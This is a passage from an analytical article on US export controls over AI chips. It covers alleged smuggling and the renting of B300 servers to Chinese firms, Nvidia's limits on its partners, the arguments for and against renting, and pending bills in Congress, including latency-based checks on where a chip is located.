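Chinese companies also rent chips inside China, which raises a different legal problem. Documents reportedly describe Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300 chips there, but their authenticity or meaning is disputed, and Moonshot denies it.

At eight chips each, the servers would hold 256 chips, worth about $13 million at the price in RiCloud AI's proposal. They would just exceed the new threshold, but that hardly matters, because no B300 could lawfully have reached China without a licence. If the documents are accurate, somebody very probably smuggled the servers, though not necessarily Moonshot. General Prohibition Ten also covers using illegally exported items, so a tenant who knew that the servers had been smuggled could be breaking US law too.

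The claim is plausible. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 B300 servers entered China, and a developer that relies on rented chips abroad could reasonably want some closer to home. These points suggest opportunity and motive, but a delivery record or a serial number would be much stronger evidence. A rental document could describe an offer that never went ahead, as the letter between RiCloud AI and Agencia apparently did.

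### Nvidia's own limits

Nvidia has reportedly required its partners to keep 51% of their capacity for customers who are not Chinese. Unlike the government's limit, this restricts the Chinese share of a data centre, however large the data centre is. An operator with 10,000 B300s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and comply with Nvidia's limit, even though that is about 20 times the BIS threshold.

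Nvidia's limit is the tighter one for operators with fewer than roughly 490 B300s. At that size the two limits are equal, because 49% of 490 is about 240. In the Japanese example the carmaker has exactly half the chips, so the operator would meet Nvidia's limit only if the reseller's non-Chinese customers used at least ten more. This assumes Nvidia counts the online shop as Chinese.

The 51% figure seems to serve a commercial purpose as well as a legal one. It would keep Chinese customers from dominating a partner's business, which makes the partner easier to defend in Washington, while preserving nearly half the market. One customer provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, which would be hard to reconcile with the limit if it applied then, although that customer did not necessarily use 73% of the chips.

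Nvidia also took a blunter step in late November, telling manufacturers to stop shipments. The instruction reportedly went to Dell and Supermicro and covered AI servers for four Southeast Asian countries. Four of the five countries on the BIS list are in Southeast Asia (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), so Nvidia may have followed that list and left out Brazil, the fifth. A complete halt would go further than the law, which still allows licensed shipments and exempts American companies' data centres.

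Nvidia is usually not the exporter of these servers, but manufacturers that ignore its instructions risk losing their supply of chips, which gives Nvidia more immediate power over the trade than BIS has. Nvidia can also reverse the halt whenever it likes. If the instruction left out Aivres, it did not cover a major supplier of Blackwell computers to the region.

### Whether Chinese companies should be able to rent

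Supporters of renting can point out that it keeps the chips outside China. If relations worsen, or a customer turns out to work for the military, the operator can cut off access within minutes, but nobody can cut off access to a server smuggled to Shanghai. The operator also knows how many chips the customer is using and who is paying, which is more than anyone knows about smuggled hardware.

American companies earn money from the arrangement too. Nvidia sells the chips, server makers build the machines, and rent from Chinese customers can help pay for capacity that others use later. Morales reported that the ByteDance deal helped Nscale win contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic worth billions of dollars. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips also keep writing software for them. If these developers lose access, Huawei and other Chinese chip makers gain customers who have no alternative.

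Opponents reply that cutting off access comes too late once a customer has downloaded its model, because the operator cannot take back the weights. BIS worries that models trained this way could help China develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation, none of which would require continued access to the original data centre.

The power to cut off a customer is also less useful if the operator cannot afford to lose that customer. An operator that gets 73% of its revenue from one tenant has a strong financial incentive to believe what that tenant tells it. An operator can also know how many chips a customer uses without knowing what the customer does with them, since cloud companies generally promise not to look at their customers' data.

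The ability to end access is therefore a good reason to prefer renting to smuggling, but it does little to show that renting is harmless. Licensing is a reasonable compromise in principle, because it lets BIS set conditions and gives the operator something to lose. But it depends on BIS being able to check how customers use the chips. Officials did not notice empty offices, and a chatbot in a recommendation system will be harder to notice.

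### Bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would give BIS explicit authority to control a foreign person's use of a restricted item over a network. BIS has since restricted much of this without the bill, by treating a new Chinese customer as an in-country transfer. A law would still make the controls easier to defend if an operator challenged them in court. It could also let BIS regulate data centres in the United States, because the bill concerns where the user is and not just where the chip goes. A later administration would also find a law harder to drop than a rule such as the AI Diffusion Rule, which this administration dropped.

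Another bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with smuggling. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to require advanced chips to have some way of confirming their location before export, and to make exporters tell BIS if they learn that a chip has gone astray. One method is to send the chip a signal from a computer at a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most five milliseconds each way:

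5 × 300 = 1,500 kilometres

The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is more than twice that distance away. A slow reply proves less, because networks are often slow for reasons unrelated to distance. Checks like this would have been very useful for Megaspeed's boxes and Supermicro's alleged dummy servers, but only if the real servers were plugged in. They would have found nothing wrong in Jakarta, because the racks were where Aivres had sent them. Chinese officials already suspect Nvidia of building tracking into the H20, and these checks would give them a reason to discourage purchases of the chips that Washington allows.

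Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Congress was weighing stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, which usually passes and so attracts proposals that might fail alone. According to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), lawmakers wanted the president's agreement first. The lopsided House vote suggests that controlling remote access faces little opposition in Congress, but Trump had approved H200 sales to China a year earlier and might not support tighter limits.
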